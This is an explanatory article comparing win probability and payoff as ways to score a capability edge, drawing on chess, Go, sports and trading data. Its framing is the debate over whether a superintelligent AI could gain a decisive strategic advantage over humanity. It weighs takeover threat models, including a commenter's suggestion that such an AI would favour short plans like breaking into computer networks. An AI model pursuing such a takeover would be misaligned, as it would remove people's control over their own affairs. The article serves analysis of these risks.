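# Win Probability and Absolute Payoff as Measures of Returns to Intelligence

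## What it means to score a capability edge

A capability edge is the amount by which one agent, such as a person, firm, army or computer program, is better than another at choosing effective actions. Two common measures of it are win probability and absolute payoff. Win probability is the chance that the agent with the edge beats a given rival in a given contest. Absolute payoff is how much more wealth, territory or output the agent gets than it would without the edge. The difference matters most in the argument over whether an artificial intelligence (AI) much more capable than people could take control of the world, because the two sides often rely on different measures.

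A player who wins 52% of even-money bets, gaining or losing one unit on each, makes an average of 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 units per bet, or about 400 units over 10,000 bets. Luck typically moves that total by about 100 units in either direction, so the chance of finishing behind is roughly one in 30,000. The edge is close to perfect when measured by win probability over the whole run, but the average payoff is only 4% of the total staked.

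The trading firm Virtu Financial is something like this bettor. It quotes prices to buyers and sellers in many markets at once and earns the small gap between the two. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2014), Virtu averaged about 3.2 million trades a day in the first quarter of 2014, and 49.6% of them lost money or broke even. In US shares the figure was 48.0%. Yet Virtu had only one losing day in the 1,278 trading days between January 2009 and the end of February 2014. On a typical day in early 2014 it took in between $1.5 million and $1.8 million by its own adjusted measure of trading income, or about fifty cents a trade. The comparison with the bettor is loose because Virtu's trades differ in size and the firm hedges them, so the share of profitable trades does not by itself determine how often Virtu has a profitable day. Whether the payoff is small also depends on the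 point of comparison. Virtu's net income of $182.2 million in 2013 was large for a firm with 151 employees but very small relative to the markets it trades in.

### Contests, stakes and margins

A bet between two people is a zero-sum contest, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. The stake is what changes hands when one side wins. For *n* even-money bets with a stake of *s* each and a win probability of *p*, the expected payoff is

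*n* × *s* × (2*p* − 1).

With *n* = 10,000, *s* = 1 and *p* = 0.52, the expected payoff is 400 units. All of it comes from the edge, because a player with no edge has *p* = 0.5 and an expected payoff of zero. Raising the stake to 1,000 units increases the expected payoff to 400,000 without changing the win probability. With a stake of zero, the player wins just as often but gains nothing. The payoff therefore cannot be calculated from the win probability without knowing the stake.

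Margin is the size of a win, and in tennis a small margin can be enough to win most matches. In a commencement speech reported by Fortune (2024), Roger Federer said he had won 80% of his 1,526 singles matches but only 54% of all points. Winning by more points does not earn a player a bigger trophy. By contrast, a fishing crew that sells its catch by weight earns more for every extra kilogram, and it hardly matters how its catch ranks against those of other boats.

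Federer's figures also show that a win probability means little unless we specify what counts as a single contest. He won 54% of his points but 80% of his matches, and the bettor has a 52% chance of winning each bet but a nearly 100% chance of finishing the run ahead. Some edges have a payoff but no win probability because there is no contest. A farmer who works out a better crop rotation, for example, harvests more wheat without beating anybody.

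Win probability and payoff can each be high or low, which gives four combinations. The figures in these examples are invented.

| | Large payoff | Small payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **High win probability** | A surgeon with ten years' practice and a new graduate apply for the same senior post. The surgeon almost certainly gets it, and a much higher salary with it. | A strong club player meets a beginner at chess, and the loser buys the coffee. |
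| **Low win probability** | A small supplier sues a large company for $10 million. Hiring a better lawyer lifts the supplier's chance of winning from 5% to 15%. | A well-read guest takes on the reigning champion of a pub quiz for a $20 prize. The reading lifts the guest's chance from 5% to 10%. |

The lawsuit is the easiest of these cases to misjudge, because the supplier will probably lose even with the better lawyer, and anyone who scores the lawyer by the verdict will then see a failure. The better lawyer still adds ten percentage points to the chance of winning a $10 million claim, which is worth $1 million on average. By the same calculation, the quiz guest's reading is worth one dollar.

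### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The actor could be a state, a company or an AI system.

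That definition draws on both scores. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, summarises the condition as a big enough gap between one project's capability and that of the others. Win probability reflects a gap over rivals, but world domination is a quantity of territory and resources held, so it belongs with payoff. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since the dominant party perhaps has to be safe from present and future attack.

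The choice of score can determine the answer before anyone looks at evidence. Someone who thinks in win probabilities will ask whether an AI would beat humanity in a conflict, and a figure near 100% will seem to settle the question. If they think in payoffs, they will instead ask how much the edge adds to the AI's resources and how the total compares with everyone else's. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used payoffs in a guest contribution to Grace's 2014 notes. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he judged conceivable but unlikely.

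Even an enormous payoff may not meet the definition of a decisive strategic advantage. Grace observes in the same notes that the copies of an AI program could together be worth far more than the rest of humanity's joint efforts without giving any one party such an advantage, because different parties might control different copies.

Payoff itself can be measured as either an absolute gain or a relative gain, meaning the gain compared with the rival's over the same period. Forethought gives a case where the two measures favor opposite policies. Suppose the United States leads in AI and its companies sell the technology abroad. The sales raise US output, but they also help other countries copy the technology and catch up, which lowers the US share of future world output. A government that wanted a richer country would allow the sales, while one that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would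 block them and accept the lost output. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) makes a related distinction between early AI leads that bring durable economic dominance and those that bring only temporary gains.

### Chess and incomes

People who expect intelligence to prevail often point to chess. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would destroy humanity, wrote in TIME in March 2023 that facing a hostile superhuman intelligence would be like "a 10-year-old trying to play chess against Stockfish 15", a program far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) repeat the comparison in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, writing that superintelligences would crush humanity as easily as modern chess programs crush the best human players. Part of the comparison's appeal, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains, is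 that one can be sure Stockfish will win without knowing any of its moves in advance.

These are claims about win probability. A checkmate in twenty moves counts the same as one in ninety, and the loser loses only the game. Yudkowsky and Soares also make an argument about payoff. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that small intellectual advantages can turn into large practical ones and can compound very quickly. That claim needs separate evidence, which chess cannot provide.

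Doubters more often point to incomes or political power. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an essay on gaps in the argument that AI threatens human existence, mentions the fairly modest pay premium that goes with a high IQ. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book, objects that chess players start with equal resources, so a small difference in intelligence can decide the game, whereas a rogue AI would start far behind governments and large companies. The review also cites Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who worked on the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and Alan Turing, who worked on breaking German codes. Their edge raised the win probability of the Allies, but none of them gained significant political power, which stayed with Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman.

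In a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected more generally to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. *Superintelligence 8*, another post for the reading group, quotes the review.

Much of this evidence is compatible. A chess grandmaster can beat nearly every dentist at chess and may well earn less than most of them. These facts don't conflict, because one concerns win probability and the other absolute payoff. Anyone who cites one against the other has switched measures without saying so.

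### Grace's "Headroom" passage

A short passage in Grace's essay, titled "Headroom", applies both scores to the same contest. Headroom is how much better than the best humans it is possible to be at a task, so it limits how far AI can surpass people. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the domains that matter but treats this as an open question, and the answer varies by task.

Some tasks leave little room for improvement. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no machine can do better within the rules. People have also collected most of the value available from improving forks, which on Grace's figure are already 95% as good as they can be. A machine might improve the design more than twice as fast as human designers do, but it could not make each fork twice as good. In other tasks, such as forecasting the weather much further ahead, better performance quickly becomes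 intractable.

Heninger and Johnson (2023) discuss weather forecasting in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially. After about ten days, simulations do worse than a guess from historical averages. Some of the error comes from sources that no amount of intelligence can remove, which puts a low limit on how well even a superintelligence could forecast. One forecaster can still beat another within that limit. Someone who could forecast one day further ahead than every rival would know hardly more about next month, but would still win most bets about that extra day.

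Grace expects plenty of headroom where thinking time is the bottleneck and doing a task twice as fast is twice as good, where the best possible performance is radically better than anything yet seen, and where people use very inefficient methods. People do mental arithmetic inefficiently, for example, because they can hold only a few digits in mind.

Competitive tasks are also on the list of tasks with a lot of headroom, because getting better at them keeps helping for as long as the opponent keeps competing and taking back what one has just won. But Grace says they also resemble tasks with little headroom, because the game is zero-sum and there is no more value for anyone to extract. If all sides invest in getting better, nobody ends up better off than before. Whether the headroom looks high or low therefore "depends on what we are asking exactly". Grace says AI systems can probably beat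 humans in such a contest, but cannot get more from the situation than humans ever got.

The passage describes two separate limits. The first is the size of the stake, since even the best lawyer imaginable cannot win more than $10 million from a $10 million claim, whoever the opponent is. The second is the opponent's response, which applies only if the opponent can respond. Grace imagines superb virtual prosecutors facing superb virtual defence attorneys, with everything left as it was, but much would change if only the prosecution had the software.

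The limit set by the stake offers less reassurance about decisive strategic advantage than it might seem to. Humans now hold all the world's land, money and governments. An AI that took all of this would gain no more than humans have already had, yet it would fully meet Bostrom's definition. Elsewhere in the essay, Grace questions whether control is zero-sum but does not develop the point.

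## Measuring an edge by how often it wins

To measure win probability, a tester runs a contest many times, holding everything fixed except the players' skill. The tester chooses the rival, sets the rules (including how long each side may think) and gives both sides the same starting resources. The share of games the stronger side wins estimates its win probability. If many players have played one another, the tester can also fit a rating to each player and use the ratings to predict results between players who have never met.

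Chess programs suit this method because they can play thousands of games in a few days. In January 2026, Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* reported 27,000 games between the latest version of Stockfish and other leading programs. Stockfish won 8,937, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358. Few other contests can be repeated so many times. Nobody can rerun a war or an election from the same starting point, so win probabilities for those events have to come from models, betting odds or analogies.

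### The Elo rating

The usual rating for chess players is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo introduced in the late 1950s. Its formula, as given by Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

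1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 points | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 points | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 points | 99% | 100 to 1 |

Every extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. After each game, the system raises a player's rating if they did better than the formula predicted and lowers it if they did worse.

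The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1000 points to everybody's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. A rating therefore has meaning only within the pool of players that produced it. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), a study of chess programs written by AI, warns that an 1800 from a pool of programs is not the same as an 1800 from a pool of people. In the study, every program played the same panel of opponents at the same speed so that their ratings would be comparable.

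The ratings of Stockfish 18, a chess program released in January 2026, differ by up to 540 points across four lists. The Computer Chess Index (2026) gives it 3553 in games where each side starts with eight seconds, and 3665 where each side starts with a little over two minutes. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives it 3829 and 4093 on two lists for games with rearranged starting positions. The best human players are rated a little above 2800, but subtracting that from any of these figures gives only a rough idea of how much stronger the program is.

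The formula predicts a score, which differs from a win probability in games that allow draws, because a draw counts as half a win. In late 2017 AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess, played 100 games against Stockfish. According to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Its score was 28 + 36 = 64 points out of 100, which corresponds to a gap of about 100 Elo points. A player who won 64 games and lost 36 would get the same rating. Stockfish also scored 64% in Schröder's test while winning only a third of its games. Anyone who cares specifically about winning or avoiding defeat therefore needs separate counts of wins, draws and losses.

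Frequent draws can also hide differences in skill. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult programs, about 95% of games between the top players end in draws, according to Glickman. A player who wins all of the remaining 5% still scores only 52.5%, which the Elo formula converts to a gap of 17 points. Ratings at the top therefore hardly move. In 2023 the sport's governing body replaced its Elo system with one that Glickman designed, in which the chance of a draw depends on the players' strength.

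### How repetition magnifies an edge

The bettor with a 52% chance of winning each even-money bet has about a 62% chance of being ahead after 100 bets. After 1,000 bets the chance is about 90%, and after 10,000 it is over 99.99%. The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of bets, but the typical swing from luck grows only with its square root. Over 100 bets, the expected lead is 4 units and the typical swing is 10. Over 10,000 bets, the expected lead is 400 units and the typical swing is 100.

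By the same rule, a player with a small edge, who wins each play with probability *p*, has a 90% chance of being ahead after roughly (1.28 / (2*p* − 1))² plays. Halving the edge quadruples the number of plays needed, from about 1,000 at 52% to 4,000 at 51% and 16,000 at 50.5%.

Professional sport shows how much repetition real contests need to reveal the better side. In *How often does the best team win?*, Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017) compared the four big North American leagues using betting odds instead of results. Two teams meet only a few times a season, so results alone are weak evidence, whereas odds reflect public knowledge of form, injuries and location. In one of their examples, the odds imply a 55.9% chance for the Chicago Cubs and 46.1% for the Arizona Diamondbacks. These add up to more than 100% because the bookmaker takes a cut, and rescaling them to total 100% gives 54.8%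 and 45.2%. Across ten or so seasons, probabilities calculated this way matched the results well in all four leagues.

The researchers used these probabilities to estimate every team's strength week by week, separately from home advantage. For each league, they then picked a week and two teams at random 1,000 times, each time calculating the stronger team's chance of winning at a neutral site. The table's second column gives the median of these chances. The third column, from Lopez's later summary in *Part II*, shows how long a playoff series would have to be for the better team to win it about 80% of the time.

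| League | Better team wins a single game | Series needed for about 80% | Strongest team has the best season record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball (NBA) | 67% | Best of 7 | 45% |
| American football (NFL) | 64% | Best of 11 | 30% |
| Ice hockey (NHL) | 57% | Best of 51 | 32% |
| Baseball (MLB) | 56% | Best of 75 | 31% |

Skill matters in baseball, since a professional team would beat a school team nearly every time. But a random pair of baseball teams is more evenly matched than a random pair of basketball teams, because the spread of team strengths in basketball is about 3.6 times as wide. A win probability close to 50% may mean that luck dominates the game or that the players are nearly equal, and we can't tell which from the probability alone.

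The last column, from *Randomness in Competitions* (2012), concerns finishing with the best record, which is harder than beating one opponent. A team must finish ahead of about thirty others, some of them almost as good, and any of them could have a lucky season. Baseball's season is ten times as long as American football's, but its games are more random, and in both sports the strongest team finishes first in under a third of seasons. A competitor who would reliably beat any single rival over a long enough series can therefore still be unlikely to finish first in a crowded field.

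### What a record of wins leaves out

A rating, like any win probability, leaves out both what is at stake and the margin of victory. A Go program trained only to win may therefore give up points it could have kept.

Ignoring the margin can make a rating a worse guide to future wins. Lopez and colleagues note that they could have used final scores, which earlier research found to predict a team's later performance better than its win-loss record. A team that has won five games by thirty points each is probably better than one that has won five by a single point.

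Estimates of very long odds rely on a chain of more even contests. In the Elo formula, an expected score of one in a million corresponds to a gap of 2400 points, but nobody has observed a million games between a weak player and a strong one. Instead, beginners play club players, club players play masters, masters play grandmasters, and the system adds up the gaps. The total is reliable only if the formula holds all the way along the chain. The method also assumes that skill can be measured on a single scale. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of ratings can fit the results.

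Direct evidence is limited to much less extreme odds. If one side loses 100 games out of 100, its true chance of winning could still be as high as about 3%, by a standard statistical rule. Showing that the chance is below one in a million would take about three million games without a win. At such odds, the stronger side may be more likely to lose because of a power cut or a software fault than because of anything its opponent does, and the formula has no term for such failures. A claim that humanity would have a one-in-a-million chance against a superhuman AI is therefore an extrapolation, even if the claim that the AI would usually win is well founded.

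### Perfect play and the Felten exchange

In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess ratings to question the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines at an ever faster pace. In a post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, Felten showed that the ratings of the best chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than thirty years. Over the same period, computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms had grown exponentially. Felten argued that if designing machines is like playing chess, exponentially better designers will produce only steady improvement, not an explosion.

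Some readers objected that a straight line in Elo is really exponential growth in quality. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Felten replied with an alternative scale, "ExpElo", which is the exponential of the Elo rating. ExpElo predicts the score from the ratio of two ratings, while Elo uses the difference, and the two scales make identical predictions about every game. Felten put the historical rate of progress at about 50 Elo points a year, which is growth of about 33% a year on an ExpElo scale where the ratio of ratings equals the odds.

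Felten considered Elo the more natural choice because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone argued about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes of equal width, 200 points each. This suggests that Elo is convenient for sorting players, but it doesn't show that each class represents an equal step in intelligence. A reader, Sami Liedes, went further and argued that players can only be ranked by strength, so any number attached to them is arbitrary and its growth rate isn't evidence of anything. Felten accepted that this was "arguably correct for chess" but said that other tasks have a natural measure, such as the error rate in recognising images.

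Liedes's objection is a serious problem for both sides of the exchange, because a record of wins cannot settle whether returns to intelligence are speeding up or slowing down. Game results show how often one player beats another as well as how players rank, but those frequencies fit Elo and ExpElo equally well. Settling the question requires an outside quantity, such as money earned or problems solved.

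Felten also argued that progress would soon level off on either scale, because programs were approaching perfect play. Suppose a player, Alice, makes a mistake on 1% of moves and each game lasts fifty moves. She then makes one mistake every two games on average, so Felten supposed that half of her games contain no mistake. Against a perfect opponent, she would break even in those games and at worst lose all the others, so she would score at least 25%. By the Elo formula, the perfect player's rating can then be at most about 200 points above hers. Felten's estimate of half is cautious, since about 60% of games would be free of mistakes if mistakes fell at random. The argument is weaker in assuming that Alice would make no more mistakes than usual against a perfect opponent, who might steer the game into positions she finds difficult.

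Felten relied on research by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, which suggested a ceiling of about 3600, the rating of a perfect chess player. Regan reasoned in *truth from zero* (2017) that slightly randomised versions of the best programs could score at least 10–15% against any strategy. A score of 10–15% corresponds to a rating gap of 300 to 380 points, and the best program at the time was rated 3226 on the list Regan trusted most. Felten estimated Stockfish's rating at about 3400 and AlphaZero's at perhaps 3500, and he expected progress to flatten within a few years.

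Progress did slow, though later than that. In the slowest games on the Computer Chess Index, Stockfish rose from 3397 in February 2018 to 3606 in October 2021, or about 56 points a year. By January 2026 it had reached 3665, a gain of only about 14 points a year. Ratings on the list are also closer together when programs have more time per move. When Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020, the new version gained 168 points in the fastest games but 90 in the slowest, probably because extra time had already brought the old version closer to perfect play.

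Stockfish's current rating on that list is above Felten's ceiling, but this doesn't refute the argument, because the lists use different scales. Estimates of the ceiling have also risen. Regan's University at Buffalo seminar notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), give a range of 3500 to 4000. Regan reasons that if Stockfish 17 can score 25% against every possible opponent, no player can have a rating above the 3800s. He warns that the data behind the notes can measure skill only up to about 3100, so any higher figure depends on further reasoning. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, puts the limit at around 4000, arguing that chess is a draw with best play and that a strong enough program can always hold that draw. Nobody has proved that chess is a draw, but results near the top of the ratings are consistent with it. Obsidian, in fifth place on a February 2026 list,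 *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, had drawn 67% of its nearly 69,000 games.

Near such a ceiling, a large difference in intelligence can produce a small difference in rating. A mind vastly more capable than Stockfish might still draw most of its games against it. The ceiling in war or business could be much higher or lower than in chess. A levelling-off in ratings also does not limit what the programs are worth. One of Felten's readers pointed out that near-perfect players can be copied without limit. Felten replied that more chess machines would make little difference to human life, and the reader answered that copies of a brilliant stock-picker would matter. Chess ratings could not have resolved this disagreement because it was about payoff.

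### Can noise cancel an edge in strategy?

Chess has a ceiling because programs can calculate so much of it. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that running a company or a country also leaves little room for extra skill, but because too much of it is unpredictable. Past a certain horizon, as with the weather, the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb, so extra intelligence doesn't help. Leaders have to make plans that play out over years and depend on many people whose behavior is hard to predict. They therefore expect AI to have a large advantage as an engineer and a much smaller one, if any, as a chief executive.

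They imagine two competing firms, one made up entirely of AI and the other run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They think the all-AI firm would probably have no great advantage. They consider this the right model for a struggle over control of the world, because people would enter it with powerful AI tools of their own.

Barak and Edelman's evidence includes scores from the Swedish army's entrance exam. Male chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean on average, compared with about 1.2 for doctors. Yet the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If processing information were the key to leadership, they argue, top executives would come from the highest 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean.

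This evidence is weak. In the online discussion of the essay *AI will change the world but won't take it over*, one commenter observed that if companies also select for anything else, such as charisma, the average test score of executives will fall even if intelligence helps at every level. In the same Swedish figures, average scores rise with company size, from 5.8 at the smallest firms to 6.7 at the largest, as one would expect if intelligence helps. The figures also cover only the human range, so we cannot infer from them what a far greater edge would do.

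The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy challenged the comparison with chaotic systems such as the weather. In a chaotic system that stays within fixed bounds, small errors eventually wipe out all information about the starting point. Wealth and technology have no such bounds on the timescales that matter, and both have kept growing over long periods. Barak answered that the growth is predictable and the rest is noise, and that a simple rule captures the growth about as well as a complicated one. That answer works for forecasting a trend from outside, but less well for an agent that can change the trend, for example by inventing something.

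Another reply is that luck can dominate each decision and still have little effect on the total over many decisions. If noise leaves the AI executive with only a 52% chance of making a better choice than a human rival in each decision, the AI has about a 90% chance of being ahead after 1,000 independent decisions of equal importance.

How far this helps depends on three conditions. First, there must be some edge, since a 50% chance remains 50% however often the contest is repeated, and Barak and Edelman think the edge may disappear altogether at long range. Second, there must be enough decisions. A leader who sets five ten-year strategies in a career, with a 52% chance of making the better choice each time, has only a 54% chance of coming out ahead on most of them. Longer horizons therefore both shrink the edge and leave fewer chances to use it. Third, the luck must be independent from one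 decision to the next, and a recession can spoil a thousand decisions at once. An AI could make many more decisions by running a thousand firms in parallel, but if the same software ran them all, they might make the same mistakes and fail together.

However, long-term success does not require a long-term plan. A company can revise its plans every week as news arrives, and if it chooses slightly better than its rivals each time, it may end the decade far ahead without forecasting more than a month at a time. Another commenter similarly argued that a superintelligence with no advantage in long-range planning would avoid elaborate plans and use short ones where it did have an advantage, such as breaking into computer networks.

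Barak and Edelman answer that people would also have AI for short-term tasks, including securing those networks. Their conclusion then depends less on noise than on whether the people's tools are as good as the AI's own and do what their users want. One commenter doubted that the tools would do what users want, noting that ChatGPT did not reliably do what people asked, which made it less useful. If the defenders' tools are even slightly worse, the AI has an edge in short, frequent contests, where small edges add up.

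## Measuring an edge by the handicap it can overcome

Two chess programs might each win 100 games out of 100 against the same club player from equal starts. One of them could still win when starting without its queen, while the other might begin to lose when starting without a knight. Results from equal starts don't show this difference, so we have to test an edge against a rival with more money, soldiers or pieces to find out whether it can overcome that disadvantage.

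A handicap test gives the weaker side extra resources until each side scores about half. The handicap at that point measures the stronger side's edge in resources. This also avoids the difficulty of measuring very small chances of winning, since 100 games are enough to estimate a score near 50% to within about ten percentage points. In chess, the stronger player gives "odds" by starting without a piece, such as a knight in "knight odds".

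### titotal's games against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal measured Stockfish's edge this way. The blogger, a casual player with an estimated rating of about 1100, put Stockfish 14 at 3549. From an equal start, the Elo formula gives a player rated 1100 about one chance in 1.3 million against it. The blogger removed pieces from Stockfish's side and played it on Lichess at its strongest setting, where it took about a second per move.

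By the usual count, a pawn is worth one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine. A full side has 39 points, excluding the king.

| Stockfish starts without | Points given up | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
| A queen | 9 | 9 wins in 10 games |
| Two bishops | 6 | 2 wins in 4 games |
| A rook | 5 | 1 win in about 50 games |
| A knight | 3 | No wins in a few games |

With an extra queen, titotal avoided risks and traded pieces at every opportunity. A lead of 39 points to 30 is 30%, but it becomes 27 to 18, or 50%, once all the bishops and knights are traded. Trades also left Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps with.

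titotal's win rate fell from about half with an advantage of two bishops to one in fifty with an advantage of a rook, although a rook is worth only one point less. titotal attributes this to the rook starting in the corner and usually doing little until late in the game. Stockfish could therefore play the opening on nearly equal terms, and it had usually won back most of the deficit before the extra rook came into play. Counting resources at full value overstates a lead when their owner cannot use them in time.

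These results come from one player and very few games. Winning nine games out of ten is consistent with a true win rate from about 55% to nearly 100%, and winning two out of four is consistent with almost any win rate.

A more serious limit is that Stockfish's developers did not build it to play a piece down. As commenters on the essay pointed out, it looks for the move that works best against perfect replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses against perfect replies, so this method gives little preference to a trap that a human would probably fall into. Grandmasters had exploited the same kind of weakness in Komodo, another conventional program. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon describes beating it at knight odds. In the last game, the pawns locked together, which left Komodo no chance for tactics, and Smerdon won slowly, in 85 moves.

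### Programs trained to play a piece down

Since 2024 the developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, have adapted it for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports a match at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with fifteen minutes a side plus ten seconds per move. Leela won fourteen games, drew two and lost two.

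Stronger grandmasters have done little better in blitz, where each side has only a few minutes. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on home computers, posted totals in April 2025 in the online discussion *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. Players from the world's top fifty, including Fabiano Caruana and Ian Nepomniachtchi, had played about 180 blitz games at knight odds. They drew about 15% and won none. Hikaru Nakamura later lost to Leela at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, despite moving first in eight of the fourteen games. In July 2025 Leela, playing without its queen, still beat Jaan Ehlvest, a former world number five, by three games to one, as Kaufman reported in the same discussion. Ehlvest was 63 and blamed the loss mainly on moving too fast.

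More thinking time narrows the gap between a human and an engine giving odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes Awonder Liang's match at knight odds, in which Liang drew four and lost six of the ten blitz games but won one and drew three of the four slower games. Joel Benjamin then won a classical match, with an hour a side, by two wins to one with five draws, though Leela has improved since. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* explains that extra time helps the weaker player much more than the one giving odds. A human with an extra piece mainly needs to avoid mistakes, which is easier with more time.

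The most careful test at a slow pace was in November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games at rook odds against players with an average rating of 2166. The humans had ninety minutes each, while Leela moved at blitz speed, and there was prize money for human wins and draws. Leela won eighteen games, drew eight and lost five. Every human winner scored at least 97% for accuracy on Lichess's measure, so winning took almost flawless play even with an extra rook.

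The table gives the approximate rating a human needs to score 50% against Leela. It combines the estimates from Jerusalem with results from a public challenge reported in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). In that challenge, Leela gave up its queen and its opponents gave up a knight. Of the grandmasters and other titled players who tried for the $300 prize, only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14.

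| Leela's handicap | Blitz | Classical |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | Above the best humans | 2600 |
| Rook | 2900 | 2400 |
| Queen for a knight | 2600 | No estimate |
| Two knights | No estimate | 2000 |
| Queen | 2400 | No estimate |

titotal's prices were therefore far too low, at least for quick games. A player rated 1100 is about 1,300 points short of breaking even at queen odds in blitz. Taken literally, the Elo formula would give that player about one point in every 1,800 games, where titotal scored nine out of ten against Stockfish. One reader of the essay, rated about 2100 on Lichess, had tried both programs. The reader beat Stockfish 16 at rook odds on the first attempt but needed more than fifty one-minute games to beat Leela once at queen odds.

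The broader claim still holds, since Xiong and the five winners in Jerusalem beat Leela with enough extra material. But the handicap that one program can overcome is only a minimum for what a better-adapted program could overcome. Stockfish was already far stronger than any human when it lost to titotal, and only a program trained differently showed how much a superhuman player could do without a queen.

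### How many stones do Go professionals need?

Go allows finer handicaps than chess because the weaker player can start with one or more extra stones on the board. Two stones are worth roughly 17 to 19 points. In even games, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, received a two-stone handicap against KataGo, one of the strongest programs, and won the match 2–1. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, says that Shin lost the first game heavily and won the second by 4.5 points. He won the decider by 11.5 points. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had twenty seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

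With that much time, two stones seem to be about the right handicap for the best human, although three games are weak evidence. Humans need more stones in faster play. *Go Lives*, by Lantz, reports that FineArt, a Chinese program, wins about 90% of its two-stone games against professionals when each side has a minute per move. Results at three stones are harder to find, but a forum discussion, *Have the new AI-inspired patterns influenced the way handicap games are played?*, mentions a professional who lost every three-stone game to KataGo, as well as a two-stone win by another professional, Choi Cheolhan.

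Shin's two-stone head start in the deciding game was worth 18.5 points and gave Shin an estimated 99% chance of winning, according to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報. Yet Shin had lost the first game with the same head start. The estimate presumably assumes that both sides play as well as a program, but the head start was worth much less to a human player.

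### Why the price is not constant

Kaufman noticed the same thing in chess long before the Leela results. In remarks that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimated how large a rating gap an extra knight offsets at different levels of play.

| Player who receives the knight | Rating gap it makes up for |
|---|---|
| International Master, about 2400 | About 1000 |
| 1800 | 600 |
| 1400 | 400 |
| 1100 | 300 |
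| 900 | 200 |
| Average eight-year-old | Perhaps 50 |

This is because weak players often lose pieces by accident. An extra knight is nearly decisive for a master, who will keep it, but a beginner may give it back within ten moves. Similarly, titotal remembers losing as a child to a much stronger parent who played without a queen, and attributes the loss to not yet knowing how to use the extra queen.

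A computer experiment supports part of this. In *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level* (2022), Hintze ran Stockfish against itself at twenty levels of strength with 21 different handicaps. The number of rating points lost with a missing piece varied a lot with the player's strength, as Kaufman said, but in a different pattern. The weakest versions lost the most points, followed by the strongest, and those in the middle lost the fewest. Hintze warns that this pattern partly reflects how the rating scale works. The raw ratings ran from about −2,500 to 5,000, and Hintze had to compress them into a realistic range. A program that looks only a move or two ahead also makes different mistakes from a human beginner, so Kaufman's estimates are probably the better guide to games between people.

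A price such as "one knight" is therefore incomplete unless it also says who receives the knight and how long they have to think.

### Can enough resources beat any intelligence?

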